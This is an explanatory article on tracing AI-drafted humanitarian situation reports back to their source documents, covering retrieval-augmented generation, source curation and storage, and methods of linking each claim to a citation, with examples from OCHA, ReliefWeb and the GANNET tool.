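# Tracing AI-written humanitarian situation reports back to their sources

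## What a situation report is and what it means to trace one

A situation report, or sitrep, is a dated, attributed document that states the needs, response, gaps and key figures of an emergency. Humanitarian organisations write them after earthquakes and floods and during epidemics and wars. Some now use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to draft them from news articles, agency bulletins and other documents. Tracing a report means finding the document, and the passage in that document, that a statement in the report came from.

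### Who writes situation reports and who acts on them

The best-known author is OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid. According to its product catalogue, partner organisations may report in depth on one sector, such as health, while OCHA covers the whole emergency. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) analyses 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019. Of these, 44 came from OCHA, four from the IFRC, the international federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, and the rest from UN agencies such as UNICEF and the World Health Organization (WHO). The IFRC's four were emergency funding requests or appeals, so "situation report" is a looser category in practice than the definition suggests.

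National authorities make their own counts, which often reach the public through the press. *Natural disasters* (2026), from Bangladesh's state news agency BSS, covers floods and landslides by district, along with the government's response. Other reports stay inside the organisation. IOM, the UN migration agency, advises staff to "Check figures" when they fill in its template for internal reports, which country offices send to regional offices and headquarters.

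Most of the public reports end up on ReliefWeb, a website that OCHA has run since 1996. According to ReliefWeb's *Piloting AI for Humanitarian Information*, the site publishes over 50,000 reports a year and receives about 15 million visitors. That makes it the obvious place for an AI tool to get source documents.

An OCHA guidance page, *Situation Report (Sitrep)*, lists the intended readers: governments, donors, aid organisations, headquarters staff, and "clusters" (groups of agencies that jointly coordinate one sector). These people decide where to send staff, supplies and money. However, *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) cites findings that the intended audience seldom reads many of these reports, particularly within the UN system.

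### What makes a figure usable

OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026) of 3 December, on Gaza and the West Bank, contains the figure of 51 fatalities. On its own the number is useless. OCHA surrounds it with four pieces of information:

- Who counted: the Ministry of Health in Gaza, which, OCHA notes, operates under the de facto authorities. OCHA passed the count on and did not make it.
- What they counted: reported fatalities, among them both people newly killed and people who died of earlier wounds.
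- Where: the Gaza Strip.
- Up to which date: 24 to 30 November, so the count was already three days old on the date of the report.

Suppose someone shortens this to "51 people were killed in Gaza last week". The number is unchanged, but the sentence is wrong, because some of the 51 may have been wounded weeks or months before. It also omits the name of the ministry, so the reader can't judge how far to trust the count.

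Dates matter even when nobody has made a mistake. The previous issue of OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026), dated 26 November, put the number of aid workers killed in Gaza since October 2023 at 600 or more. The next issue, a week later, gave at least 602 as of 27 November. The two figures are consistent, but they seem to conflict if their dates are left out.

News articles make tracing harder because they often repeat an agency's number. Pajhwok Afghan News' *More than 92,000 Afghans affected by natural disasters this year* (2026) credits its headline figure to OCHA. Open Magazine's *Afghanistan Natural Disasters* (2026) gives more than 97,000 for the same country and year. The two outlets may have correctly copied figures from different updates, but a reader who has only the two numbers cannot tell.

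Machine-written reports seem especially prone to losing this kind of information. Kumar compared 121 professional reports with 261 that language models had written from social media posts, across five disasters. AI judges scored how well each report covered 15 types of information. In all 12 combinations of disaster and judge, the professional reports did better than the best set of machine reports at giving the report's date, issuing organisation, series and authority. The comparison slightly favours the professional reports, since social media posts don't carry report numbers or official dates. But it shows that a draft can cover the expected topics and still lack the details people need to act on it.

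### Why agencies want language models for this work

Writing these reports by hand takes a lot of labour, and fewer people are available to do it. ReliefWeb's *2025*, a review of that year, describes the site parting with nearly two-thirds of its team while pushing hard for automation. It also reports about 20 per cent fewer humanitarian updates than the year before. Individual aid workers have taken up AI without waiting for their employers. In the survey behind Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), 75 per cent of 1,729 respondents used AI tools daily or weekly, and 23 per cent said their organisation had a formal AI policy. The respondents chose to take part, so the 75 per cent figure probably overstates use across the sector.

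Several organisations have gone further and built dedicated tools. The organisation Data Friendly Space used an AI platform to produce GANNET SituationHub's *Sudan Crisis Situation Analysis* (2026), and people checked the output. The report, published on ReliefWeb, covers one week in January. *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026) describes an "AI Situation Room" that the aid organisation iMMAP has piloted, with analysts involved at critical stages. ReliefWeb piloted extracting key figures from reports, but staffing changes stopped the work before it went into production. The pilot had also raised questions about consistency and validation that the team would have had to settle first.

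OCHA itself uses a model for a narrower task, writing the short summaries attached to the alerts that its HDX Signals service sends out when a crisis worsens. Centre for Humanitarian Data's *HDX Signals alerting humanitarians to deteriorating crises* reports that the UN's emergency fund had used these alerts to inform allocations of more than $46 million, and that staff review every alert before it goes out. HDX Signals' *Prompts* reproduces the instructions to the model, GPT-5. Most of the longer prompts instruct it to use only the information provided and to leave out specific numbers. That is sensible for a summary that sits beside a chart, but a situation report can't leave out the numbers, because they are much of the reason for writing it.

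### Hallucination and retrieval-augmented generation

The precaution exists because a language model writes by choosing likely next words, using patterns learned from its training text. This process does not look up facts. If someone asks for the number of people displaced by last week's flood, the model may give a plausible figure that has no basis. This is usually called hallucination, which an editor's note in *Beyond the algorithm* (Mahanta and Johnson, 2026) defines as a false or misleading response presented as a certain fact.

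The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the tool first finds relevant passages and then has the model write from them. Both GANNET SituationHub and the research system of Decostanzi and colleagues do this in four steps.

1. Collect. People choose the publishers, and the tool stores their documents. Decostanzi and colleagues drew on 142 online sources, with about 40 per cent of the material from ReliefWeb. For each emergency they kept the documents that matched one country and one week, which left between 47 and 143.
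2. Split. The tool cuts each document into passages, in this case of four sentences each. A whole report is too long and covers too many subjects to compare with a single question.
3. Retrieve. Given a question, such as how many people have lost their homes, the tool looks for the passages closest to it in meaning. Closeness in meaning is all it measures at this point. A passage with last month's figure may match as well as one with today's.
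4. Write. The model receives the question and the retrieved passages, with instructions to answer only from them and to cite the source of each part of the answer.

The second step can lose information without anyone noticing. In OCHA's issue of 26 November, one highlight gives WHO's count of 692 suspected meningitis cases, with dates but no place. Further down, OCHA reports that 47 Palestinians were injured "during the reporting period". That period, 17 to 23 November, is given at the top of the section, under the heading "West Bank". A tool that extracts only the sentence about injuries loses the place and the dates.

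RAG makes hallucination less likely but doesn't rule it out. The model can still add a detail from its training, conflate two passages or misread one. In their evaluation, Decostanzi and colleagues still found citations whose passages did not support the claim, so people need some way to check claims against their sources.

### Three grains of tracing

Take an invented sentence from an AI-written flood report:

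> Floods had displaced 4,200 people in Belmora district by 12 March.

Suppose that it came from an equally invented source, a twelve-page relief agency bulletin dated 13 March, which contains this passage:

> By 12 March, floods had forced 4,200 people in Belmora district to leave their homes. The district disaster office counted them at eleven public shelters. It has not yet reached three villages north of the river.

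The least precise kind of tracing leads only to the document. The reader clicks a link and the bulletin opens at page one. The reader can find out who published it and when, but has to search twelve pages for the number, and may stop at the wrong figure if 4,200 also appears as the number of blankets the agency handed out.

Tracing to a passage gives the reader the three sentences above. They take seconds to read and show who did the counting, which the report left out. Decostanzi and colleagues also trace to the passage, and each of their citations includes the original paragraph, the document's title and a link. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attaches supporting snippets to the evidence its system extracts from ReliefWeb reports, so that people can audit the results.

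At the finest grain, the tool would highlight the exact words, in this case "4,200 people in Belmora district" and the date. This is the quickest to check, and it may be all a reader needs for a bare number. But a reader who sees only those words will miss the three villages that nobody has reached, which are a good reason to write "at least 4,200". Highlighting the words inside the full passage avoids this problem.

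### Origin, support and truth

People often say that a claim "checks out" against its source, and they can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that the claim came from this passage, which depends on how the sentence was produced. The model might have taken the 4,200 from a newspaper article that was also among its documents, and the tool might then have attached the bulletin because the wording matched. Some tools choose or correct their citations after the text is written. Mahanta and Johnson report a failure of this sort in the GANNET SituationHub for Myanmar. The system cited a UNICEF document but had pulled the information from a similar report on Cameroon, because of an error in how the tool had taken in and tagged its sources.

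Or they may mean that the passage supports the claim, in the sense that anyone who accepts the passage must accept the claim too. The passage does support the Belmora sentence. If the sentence said "4,200 families" instead of "4,200 people", the passage would no longer support it, although the link would still open the right bulletin and the number would still match.

A report and a social media post can contain the same number without stating the same fact. A program searched a day's posts for the figures in official reports on the same disaster. Kumar checked 25 of its matches by hand, and in only four did the post and the report state the same fact. For figures from the machine-written reports, 24 out of 25 did. The models had written their reports from those posts, so a shared number usually meant a shared fact. The official reports had other sources, and most of their matches were coincidence.

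Finally, people may mean that the claim is true. The Belmora passage could fully support the sentence even if the real number was 3,900, because the disaster office had counted some families twice as they moved between shelters. The real number could also be far higher, depending on the three villages. Some source material is deliberately misleading. Mahanta and Johnson write that after the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the SituationHub automatically took in material that reviewers later identified as government propaganda. The Myanmar Information Management Unit flagged it during a manual review, and staff at Data Friendly Space then excluded it from the analysis. A claim drawn from that material could have had the right origin and full support and still have been false.

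Each question needs a different check. For a claim's origin, someone has to look at the tool's records of which passages the model received, and even those show only what the model could have used. For support, a person compares the claim with the passage, which is the check that a citation makes easy. Checking whether the claim is true requires evidence from outside the passage, such as an independent second count or a phone call to the district disaster office.

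## Choosing, storing and labelling the source documents

Before a tool writes anything, someone has to decide which documents it may read, how much of each to keep and how to label them. Mistakes at this stage can make a report wrong even when the model reproduces its sources accurately. If the tool has filed last year's bulletin under this year's date, the model will give last year's figure as this year's, and the source passage will still appear to support the claim.

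### Open web search and curated lists

A tool can find source documents through open web search, reading whatever a search engine returns, or collect them only from a curated list of publishers. Many aid workers probably rely on open search without having chosen it, because general-purpose assistants can search the web by themselves. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Collective action in localised humanitarian AI* (2026) found that 67.8 per cent of the aid workers who answered its survey use commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Claude.

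The advantage of open search is that it can find a local radio station's article an hour after it appears, or a report by a small charity that nobody thought to put on a list. But it also brings in unreliable pages, including AI-generated ones. Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights organisation WITNESS, says that AI-generated content was a small share of what fact-checkers dealt with a year ago and may now be the majority in the current Middle East conflicts. Gregory is talking largely about images and videos on social media, so the share among the text pages that a reporting tool reads could be much lower. Software can't be relied on to remove this content, since Gregory puts the accuracy of detection tools at 85 to 90 per cent at best, for high-quality files in major languages. Filtering by subject, as the research tool FloodBrain does with its web results, doesn't help either, because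 a fabricated article about the right flood would still count as relevant.

ReliefWeb is a ready-made curated collection that draws on more than 4,000 sources and combines editorial review with AI tagging and automated import. However, its *Terms & Conditions*, in a version archived in 2018, disclaim any endorsement of the accuracy of what others post there. A document's presence on ReliefWeb is therefore decent evidence that it comes from the organisation named on it, but much weaker evidence that its contents are true.

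A list also has gaps that follow from its purpose. According to ReliefWeb's *FAQs for Information Seekers*, the site typically covers severe disasters in highly vulnerable countries, or disasters with a call for international assistance. A moderate flood in a richer country may never appear, even if it badly affects people there.

Both methods miss some information. In Sudan, volunteer networks called Emergency Response Rooms coordinate aid through WhatsApp groups, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) credits them with helping more than 11.5 million people since the war began in 2023. A search engine is unlikely to index those messages. For a tool to use them, someone in the network would have to turn them into a dated document with a named author, and decide whether publishing that name would endanger anyone.

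Open search takes little work to set up, but someone then has to judge unfamiliar publishers for every new report. With a curated list, most of that judging happens at the start. After that, someone has to add publishers when a crisis spreads, repair the collection process when a website changes its layout, and remove publishers that turn out to be unreliable. A small team could plausibly do this for the 142 sources that Decostanzi and colleagues used. ReliefWeb already does much of this selection and upkeep, and anyone who registers a name for their application may use its API, which lets programs fetch its records. But a tool that depends on ReliefWeb can also be affected by its staffing problems.

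For a report that somebody has to sign, a curated list seems the safer default. Web search can suggest additional documents, which a person approves before the tool may cite them. This process is slowest in the first hours of an emergency, when the list is likely to be shortest, and some teams may reasonably decide that the delay is too long.

### Whose documents AI assistants cite

In *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (African Arguments, August 2026), Hezron Ochiel examined whether open search brings in more local sources. Ochiel asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity humanitarian questions about ten African countries, on subjects such as conflict, displacement, hunger, health and water. Ochiel then classified the organisations behind the 1,083 citations that could be verified.

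Only 60 of the citations (5.5 per cent) went to organisations based in the country in question, while 68.8 per cent went to UN agencies and other multilateral organisations. UNICEF was the most cited organisation, and the top ten together received 58.8 per cent of the citations.

Countries vary widely around the average. Kenyan sources account for 31 of the 60 local citations, and the other nine countries combined account for 29. Ochiel found no local source among 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of the Congo, none for Sudan and one for Somalia. Kenya's lead may be partly due to the many humanitarian organisations with regional offices in Nairobi, so a "local" source isn't always close to the people affected.

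Sources were more fully available for some assistants than for others, which could have distorted the totals. Ochiel analysed ChatGPT separately because its sources were available for all 90 questions. Of ChatGPT's citations, 7.2 per cent came from the affected country and 70.9 per cent from UN or multilateral bodies, so missing sources probably don't explain the overall pattern.

Other limits are harder to get around. Ochiel asked every question in English, although much of the local material on these countries is presumably in French, Portuguese or Arabic. The study also has no count of the suitable local documents that existed for each question, so it's unclear whether the search engine passed over good local reports or there were few online to find. And a citation identifies a document's publisher, who may not have gathered the facts in it. Some of the UN reports, for example, may well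 rest on counts by local groups.

In *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?*, Whitehead (2026) reports from the same index that 28 of the 33 answers citing a local organisation also cited a United Nations source. Local organisations therefore seldom appeared in place of the UN.

About two-thirds of what the assistants cited came from large publishers that anyone would put on a curated list, which weakens the main argument for using open search in a reporting tool. A curated list also lets its owner add a Congolese health authority or a Sudanese newspaper by name and search in French or Arabic, but someone has to do that work. A list of only UN agencies would cover local sources worse than the assistants did.

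### What a source record needs

The tool needs a source record for each document it stores, made up of the text and labels that identify the document. The table below shows an example record for the invented flood bulletin from Belmora district and, for each field, a check that would be impossible if that field were empty.

| Field | Belmora bulletin | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A relief agency | A reader can't judge how far to trust the document, and an operator can't find everything from a publisher that proves unreliable |
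| Author | The agency's field office, quoting the district disaster office | A reviewer doesn't know whom to call, and may take two reports of one original figure for independent counts |
| Publication date | 13 March | Nobody can tell which of two updates is newer |
| Date the figures refer to | 12 March | An old count can pass for a current one |
| Place | Belmora district | A figure for one area can end up in a report on another |
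| Language | English | A reviewer can't tell that the tool has translated the passage, or find a colleague who can read the original |
| Address | Link to the bulletin | A reader can't reach the original or see whether it has changed |
| Stored copy | The file and its text, saved on 14 March | Nobody can check the claim once the page has changed or gone |

Errors occur in these fields in ordinary practice. Data Friendly Space's *Myanmar Earthquake Situation Report* (2025), published a week after the earthquake, cites its sources by publisher and date, with a link. Analysts wrote it with help from GANNET, so an outsider can't tell whether a person or the software made a given error.

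- Four citations read "UNICEF 31/02/2025", a date that doesn't exist. The links lead to a UNICEF update of 31 March. A program that checked for valid dates would have caught this.
- "The Gleaner 01/05/2024" leads to an article whose web address contains the date 1 April 2025. Anyone filtering by the label would discard the article as having been written almost eleven months before the earthquake.
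- "UNICEF 01/04/2025" leads to a report on January and February 2025, before the earthquake. The analysts cite it, along with a European Commission source, for hospitals and schools that the earthquake damaged. The label may be quite correct as a publication date, which is why a record needs the other date as well.
- "Euro News 29/03/2025" leads to a page in Spanish. Nothing in the label warns an English-speaking reader.

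Correct citation dates help explain conflicting figures. The report puts the number of children separated from their families at 184 in one part and around 120 in another. The citation for the second figure is dated 29 March, which suggests it is an older count.

One of the Reuters links ends in a tag naming ChatGPT as the visitor's source. Someone probably found the article by asking the chatbot, then pasted the link into the report. There is nothing wrong with that, but it means documents from open search can enter a report that otherwise draws on a curated collection. A field recording how each document was found would be useful.

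Copying labels automatically from a web page is risky too. allAfrica's *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (2026) is a republication of Ochiel's article. The visible text credits African Arguments and gives the date as 28 August, but the hidden data that programs read gives 31 August. A tool that used only the hidden data could record the republication as a separate study, from a different publisher and three days newer. The author field in the follow-up on iAfrica may also be misleading. It lists Whitehead, but the summary refers to "my" index, which is Ochiel's, so Whitehead may only have uploaded the piece.

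Tools that collect reports from ReliefWeb get some labels with them. ReliefWeb's *API Fields tables* include a report's language, primary country and origin. These labels describe the whole document, but one document often contains figures for several places and periods, so a sensible design also labels each passage. A passage inherits the document's place and dates unless a heading or sentence in the document gives more specific ones. In the OCHA report on Gaza and the West Bank, for example, the passage about 47 injured Palestinians would get "West Bank" and "17 to 23 November" from the top of its section.

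### Why a live link is not enough

A link leads to whatever is at that address today, and the original page may be gone. This happened with the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded service that forecasts food crises and that many agencies used. On 27 January 2025 the US aid agency USAID ordered the contractor that managed FEWS NET to stop work. The website went offline two days later, according to the news site Context. Chase-Lubitz (2025), in *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze*, described FEWS NET as a critical source of data on nearly 30 countries.

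The old reports went offline along with the new forecasts. The broadcaster KVIA reported that decades of data were lost from view, and that other governments could no longer reach data they had used to plan food relief. The US Geological Survey put some material on a substitute site, but its programme manager told Context that this was in no way a replacement and that a large gap remained. In the same article, the food security researcher Erin Lentz said that much of the data's value is in showing whether conditions are getting better or worse, and that such data is hard to rebuild afterwards.

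The FEWS NET site returned in June 2025. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* notes that one report had come out in May while the site was still down. In its announcement, FEWS NET promised to restore full geographic coverage over the following months. For about five months, anyone who clicked a FEWS NET link in a situation report could not have reached the evidence, even if the citation was correct. An agency that had saved the documents could have kept checking situation reports against them.

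A stored copy doesn't help when a publisher stops issuing new reports. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 a former USAID official noticed that FEWS NET had posted nothing recent on Somalia. FEWS NET had also left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of a regular brief on food aid needs. The State Department then said that reporting on all three would resume in September. During a gap like this, a tool that looks for the latest FEWS NET report on Somalia will find an old one and may present it as current. The tool could record how often each publisher normally reports and warn the user when an expected update hasn't appeared.

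Links can also keep working while the text behind them changes, which is harder to notice than an error page. For example, OCHA's country offices update their digital situation reports in place. *Form Fields*, the guide for people who fill in these reports, asks for a new date after each substantial change. A reader who follows a month-old citation may find a newer number and conclude that the AI made a mistake. The Myanmar report, for instance, gives a funding gap of $601.8 million and cites OCHA's general page on Myanmar, "accessed 04/04/2025". The access date is useful, but it doesn't let a reader see the page as it was on that day.

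Publishers sometimes withdraw documents. ReliefWeb's 2018 terms allow organisations to request withdrawal of their material at any time. If they do so because a figure was wrong, anyone who has used that figure needs to know.

The tool should save the original file, the text it extracted, and the time of saving. Extraction can scramble a table or drop a heading, and such errors can be found only by checking the text against the original. The tool should also compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes. When it revisits the document's web address, it can compare fingerprints and, if they differ, save the new version beside the old one. Each citation should point to the version given to the model.

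ReliefWeb documents often have a second address. A reply to Rias (2026) in *ReliefWeb API*, a developers' forum, explains that a report's record contains a link to the file, and gives as an example a PDF on ReliefWeb's own site. That link helps if the original publisher's site fails, but not if ReliefWeb goes down or removes the file.

### Copyright and stored text

Keeping full copies can conflict with copyright. ReliefWeb is open to everyone, but it warns API users that reports may contain material owned by the original source. In the version of its *Map and Infographic Permission* archived in 2023, ReliefWeb asks people who want to re-use a report to contact its source directly. A team that collects from hundreds of publishers may therefore face a separate set of conditions for each one.

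Conditions for reuse vary a good deal. UNHCR's *Terms & Conditions*, from the UN refugee agency's data portal, let people reproduce extracts for research or private study if they name the source and give the web address, but cover copying substantial portions of the site separately. The stricter terms of IOM's Emergency Manual let people view, download and print the material for personal, non-commercial use. Most other uses require explicit permission, including translation and extraction, and splitting a document into passages for a language model looks a lot like extraction.

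Whether an organisation may copy a document depends on national law as well as the website's terms. Many countries allow some copying for research, quotation or news reporting even if the publisher objects, but the rules differ, so an organisation that plans to store the full text of many documents needs legal advice. A cautious organisation would let only the people who check reports see the complete copies, and show everyone else a short passage with a link. If a publisher refuses even that, the tool can keep the labels, the address and the fingerprint, and use the fingerprint to check whether a copy obtained later is the same document.

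This leaves outside readers worse off than staff, because they depend on the live link for everything beyond the short passage. Agencies could reduce the problem by publishing their own reports under licences that allow storage and re-use.

### What went wrong in GANNET

The best public account of failures at this stage comes from Data Friendly Space, which operates the GANNET SituationHub tool. In it, Mahanta and Johnson describe several errors in the tool but don't say how common they were.

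Propaganda entered GANNET after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025 because of a failure in source selection. Mahanta and Johnson write that every source enters GANNET through human curation. Data Friendly Space's *GANNET SituationHub*, the product's web page, advertises thousands of verified sources, including news outlets, social media and government reports. Both statements can be true if people approve the publishers and the software then adds each new document automatically. The propaganda had the wording and layout of ordinary crisis updates, and GANNET had no way to distinguish the two.

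Noticing the propaganda took local knowledge. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, which flagged it, had itself been piecing together the damage from satellite images, local reports and private citizens, according to the UN's development agency, UNDP. Mahanta and Johnson are not quite clear about how far the propaganda got. They say that staff kept it out of the analysis used for aid decisions, but also that it had entered analytical output before anyone caught it. It may have reached only drafts.

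A reader who opened the citation would probably not have noticed a problem, because the passage would have supported the claim. The publisher's name would have been the best clue, but only to a reader who knew Myanmar's media. The immediate remedy was to override the software and exclude the material. More generally, Data Friendly Space says analysts correct errors by hand before publication and work with the technical team on the system's instructions and choice of sources. Mahanta and Johnson concede that the override was reactive and that curation alone is not enough.

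A tool need not exclude government sources altogether, as long as it attributes their figures. Data Friendly Space's earthquake report attributes a count of 3,145 deaths to the de facto government, and also gives a higher figure of 3,838 from local media and humanitarian assessments. Readers can draw their own conclusions from the difference, which they couldn't do if the tool had mixed the government's figure into the text without attribution.

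The UNICEF citation with content from a report on Cameroon was a labelling error. If the citation opened the UNICEF document on the web, a reader would probably have noticed the error, because the claim wasn't there. If it showed only the passage stored under the wrong label, the text would have matched the claim, and the reader would have needed a clue such as the name of a Cameroonian town. That is a good reason to show the stored passage and the original document together. Analysts pass such errors to the technical team for adjustment, though Mahanta and Johnson don't say what the team adjusted. One simple safeguard would be to compare the place names in each document with the country on its label.

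For the Occupied Palestinian Territories, GANNET repeatedly merged information from Gaza and the West Bank. Gaza was in an acute emergency, while the West Bank had different problems. The merged text made Gaza look less desperate than it was and misdescribed what people in the West Bank needed.

A reader might have noticed this by opening one citation, if the passage was plainly about Gaza and the claim was about the whole territory. But if the tool had added a figure for Gaza to one for the West Bank and cited both passages, each link would have been correct. A reader checking them one at a time could easily have approved a total that was useless for deciding where to send aid. Country labels would not have prevented this, since both places would usually get the same one. Data Friendly Space reconfigured the system to work by governorate, the administrative unit below country level.

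In the same deployment, the system picked up terms from its sources that the operators considered inappropriate for humanitarian analysis. Some sources, for example, used "occupation forces" where others used "Israeli military". A reader could see such wording in the report itself, but would need to compare several sources to recognise it as one side's. The operators also chose not to name certain organisations, in order to protect staff and keep access to people in need. Mahanta and Johnson admit that this makes the reports somewhat less accurate. It also makes tracing harder, because a reader who finds a name in the source document but not in the report can't tell whether it was left out deliberately or by mistake unless the report explains the policy.

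## Linking each claim to a passage while the report is written

Once a tool has stored and labelled its documents, it has to link each claim it writes to a source passage. Developers can design it to do this before the model writes a sentence, while it writes, or after it has finished. The timing affects how often the links are right and whether they show where a claim came from.

### Logging a snippet for each source and question

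FloodBrain, a research tool that writes flood reports from web pages, gathers its evidence before it writes. Colverd, Darm and colleagues (2023), in *FloodBrain*, describe a process that comes down to five steps:

1. The user picks a flood from the lists of three disaster services, one of which is ReliefWeb. The choice produces a search phrase such as "Flooding Paraguay Mar 2023".
2. FloodBrain searches the web for that phrase and for related ones that a language model suggests, and stores the text of each page it finds.
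3. The model judges whether each page is relevant to the flood, and FloodBrain drops the pages that fail.
4. The model reads each remaining page and answers a set of questions on the themes a flood report should cover.
5. The model summarises the answers into one report.

For each page and question, FloodBrain logs a snippet of the page that answers the question. Users can then "inspect" the report to see the snippets grouped by question. Colverd and colleagues advise doing this before sharing a report officially.

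In a test on 26 reports, the relevance check kept 252 of 611 pages. This saved 1,795 calls to the model, or five for each rejected page, and cut computing costs by 59 per cent. The check did little to improve the reports. With it switched off, they shared about 4 per cent fewer single words with human-written ReliefWeb reports on the same floods, but about 6 per cent more two-word phrases. One likely reason is that an irrelevant page doesn't answer the questions, so the tool would drop it anyway. The check may also have rejected some useful pages. A reviewer could look for those if the tool kept a list of what it had rejected and why.

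In another test, four people compared FloodBrain's reports on ten floods with ReliefWeb's and scored their consistency from one to five. Reports written with GPT-4 averaged 3.23, and those written with two other models averaged just under 2.8. GPT-4 was also used to score the reports, and its scores followed the human ones fairly closely (a correlation of 0.78). But these tests compare finished reports with each other, so they don't measure whether FloodBrain's snippets support its sentences.

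Users have trouble tracing a sentence in the report to its snippet. On average about ten pages per flood passed the check, so with five questions there could be around fifty snippets. Suppose the final report contains the sentence "About 4,000 people have left their homes". A user opens the snippets on displacement and finds 4,200 in one, 3,900 in another and "thousands" in a third. The model may have rounded one of the figures or chosen a number between them. The snippets show what material the model had, but the final summarising step merged them, and the log as described doesn't link a sentence in the report to the snippets behind it.

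A patient reviewer can still search through fifty snippets for a few important figures, but doing so for every claim would take about as long as writing the report.

### Asking the model to cite as it writes

One way to keep claims traceable is to have the model cite passages as it writes. The tool numbers the passages it gives to the model and instructs the model to put the right number after each claim. Decostanzi and colleagues do this for situation reports. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a stricter version for general questions. Their models had to end every sentence with exactly one citation and to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient.

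A model produces these numbers the same way it produces words, so the instruction makes a citation likely but doesn't guarantee the right one. Software can at least check that every sentence has a number and that the number belongs to a real passage. Khan and Bhuyan discarded any answer in which even one sentence broke the rule.

Given the same passages, the four models tested declined to answer between 15 and 52 per cent of the questions. That spread should worry anyone who plans to fill the "information gaps" part of a situation report automatically, because a refusal may mean that no source has the figure, or only that the model is cautious. Someone should check the retrieved passages before telling donors that there is no data.

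A tool can also prompt the model to quote the words that support each claim. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two small open models follow each claim with a document's identifier and a verbatim quotation from it. They scored the results from 0 to 100 against reference answers. On biomedical questions, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, scored 58 for citing the right documents but only 6 for quoting the right words.

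One remedy for inexact quotations restricts the model while it writes a quotation, so that it can only choose words that continue a real passage. Another lets the model write freely, then replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the document it named. On general-knowledge questions, the first remedy raised Qwen's score for quotations from 13 to 55, and the second raised it to 62. On the biomedical questions the gains were smaller, and the other model, Gemma, got worse with both. Larger commercial models may well quote more accurately, but a team would have to test that on its own documents.

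The order of the documents also seems to matter. On the biomedical questions, 82 per cent of the citations went to the first two of five documents. If a tool always lists UN reports before local newspapers, it could cite the newspapers less often as a result. Running the same question again with the passages shuffled would show whether the order makes a difference.

Quotations are worth the extra work because a simple text search can confirm that the quoted words appear in the stored document. This check needs no AI and takes almost no time. It would catch an invented quotation, but not a real one that fails to support the claim.

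Some model providers build citing into the model's instructions. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the template that Cohere supplies for its Command R+ model. The model first predicts which documents are relevant, then which ones it should cite. It then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes the answer again with them, so it adds the individual citations to text that already exists.

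### Selecting the supporting words first

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that reverses the usual order by choosing each sentence's citation before writing the sentence. A model first copies out passages from the documents to use in the text, and the tool discards any that it can't find in the originals. The model then groups the remaining passages, with one group for each planned sentence, and writes the sentences one at a time.

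From the Belmora bulletin, the method might select "floods had forced 4,200 people in Belmora district to leave their homes" and "It has not yet reached three villages north of the river". If it put both in one group, the model could write that floods had displaced at least 4,200 people and that three villages were still to be counted. The reader would see exactly those two extracts.

People compared the results with those of a system that cites whole documents. For answers to questions, selecting first raised the share of sentences fully supported by their citations from 88 per cent to 94 and cut the time needed to check a text from 59 seconds to 35. For summaries of several news articles, which are closer to a situation report, it cut checking time from 47 seconds to 22 but lowered the share of supported sentences from 89 per cent to 80.

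The lower figure has a fairly harmless explanation. About 42 per cent of the unsupported sentences had partial support, and the details missing from the extracts were often in the same source sentence or an adjacent one. The model was given the documents with the selected words highlighted, so it could use details from the surrounding text. A reader shown the extract highlighted within the full passage would find many of these details immediately.

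*VeriTrace* (2026) describes a stricter design. While the system searches, it stores verbatim quotations, each with its own identifier. A planner assigns quotations to sections using an index that doesn't contain their text. The writer then receives only the quotations assigned to the section it is writing. This prevents the writer from borrowing from neighbouring sentences or from evidence meant for another section, although the writer can still add something from its training.

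The restriction also causes a problem with humanitarian documents, because the writer can't look up a place or date that appears only in a heading. Each quotation therefore needs to include its passage's labels.

*ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for answering questions from research papers, instructs its model to extract passages and never paraphrase them, so the model writes no text of its own. One version of the instructions also asks for the sentence that introduces the topic and the one that interprets the result, which reduces the risk of a misleading extract. A situation report made entirely of extracts would be repetitive and hard to read. But in the box of key figures at the top, quoting the original sentence for each number may work better than having the model write a new one.

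Selecting first requires several calls to the model for each text, so it is slower and costs more than writing in one go. Any figure the model leaves out of the first selection also can't appear later. For a report that people will check line by line, halving the checking time probably justifies the extra computing.

### Matching citations after the text exists

A tool can also look for a passage that fits each claim after the model finishes writing. In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 18 per cent of the methods that use outside documents search for evidence after writing, while 58 per cent retrieve it beforehand.

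Matching claims to sources after a report is written can find more of the right sources than citing while writing. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, mostly with the same small model. On one set of open questions, the most advanced method that matched afterwards found 75 per cent of the expected citations, compared with 37 per cent for the most advanced method that cited while writing. On a set of factual claims, citing while writing was more accurate, scoring 94 per cent against 75. Saxena and colleagues recommend matching afterwards for most high-stakes work, and citing while writing where precision matters most.

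That advice doesn't transfer easily to situation reports, because they are high-stakes and also need precision. The methods differed in more than their timing, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the timing contributed. A wrong citation may also do more harm than a missing one, because a reviewer can see at a glance that a citation is missing.

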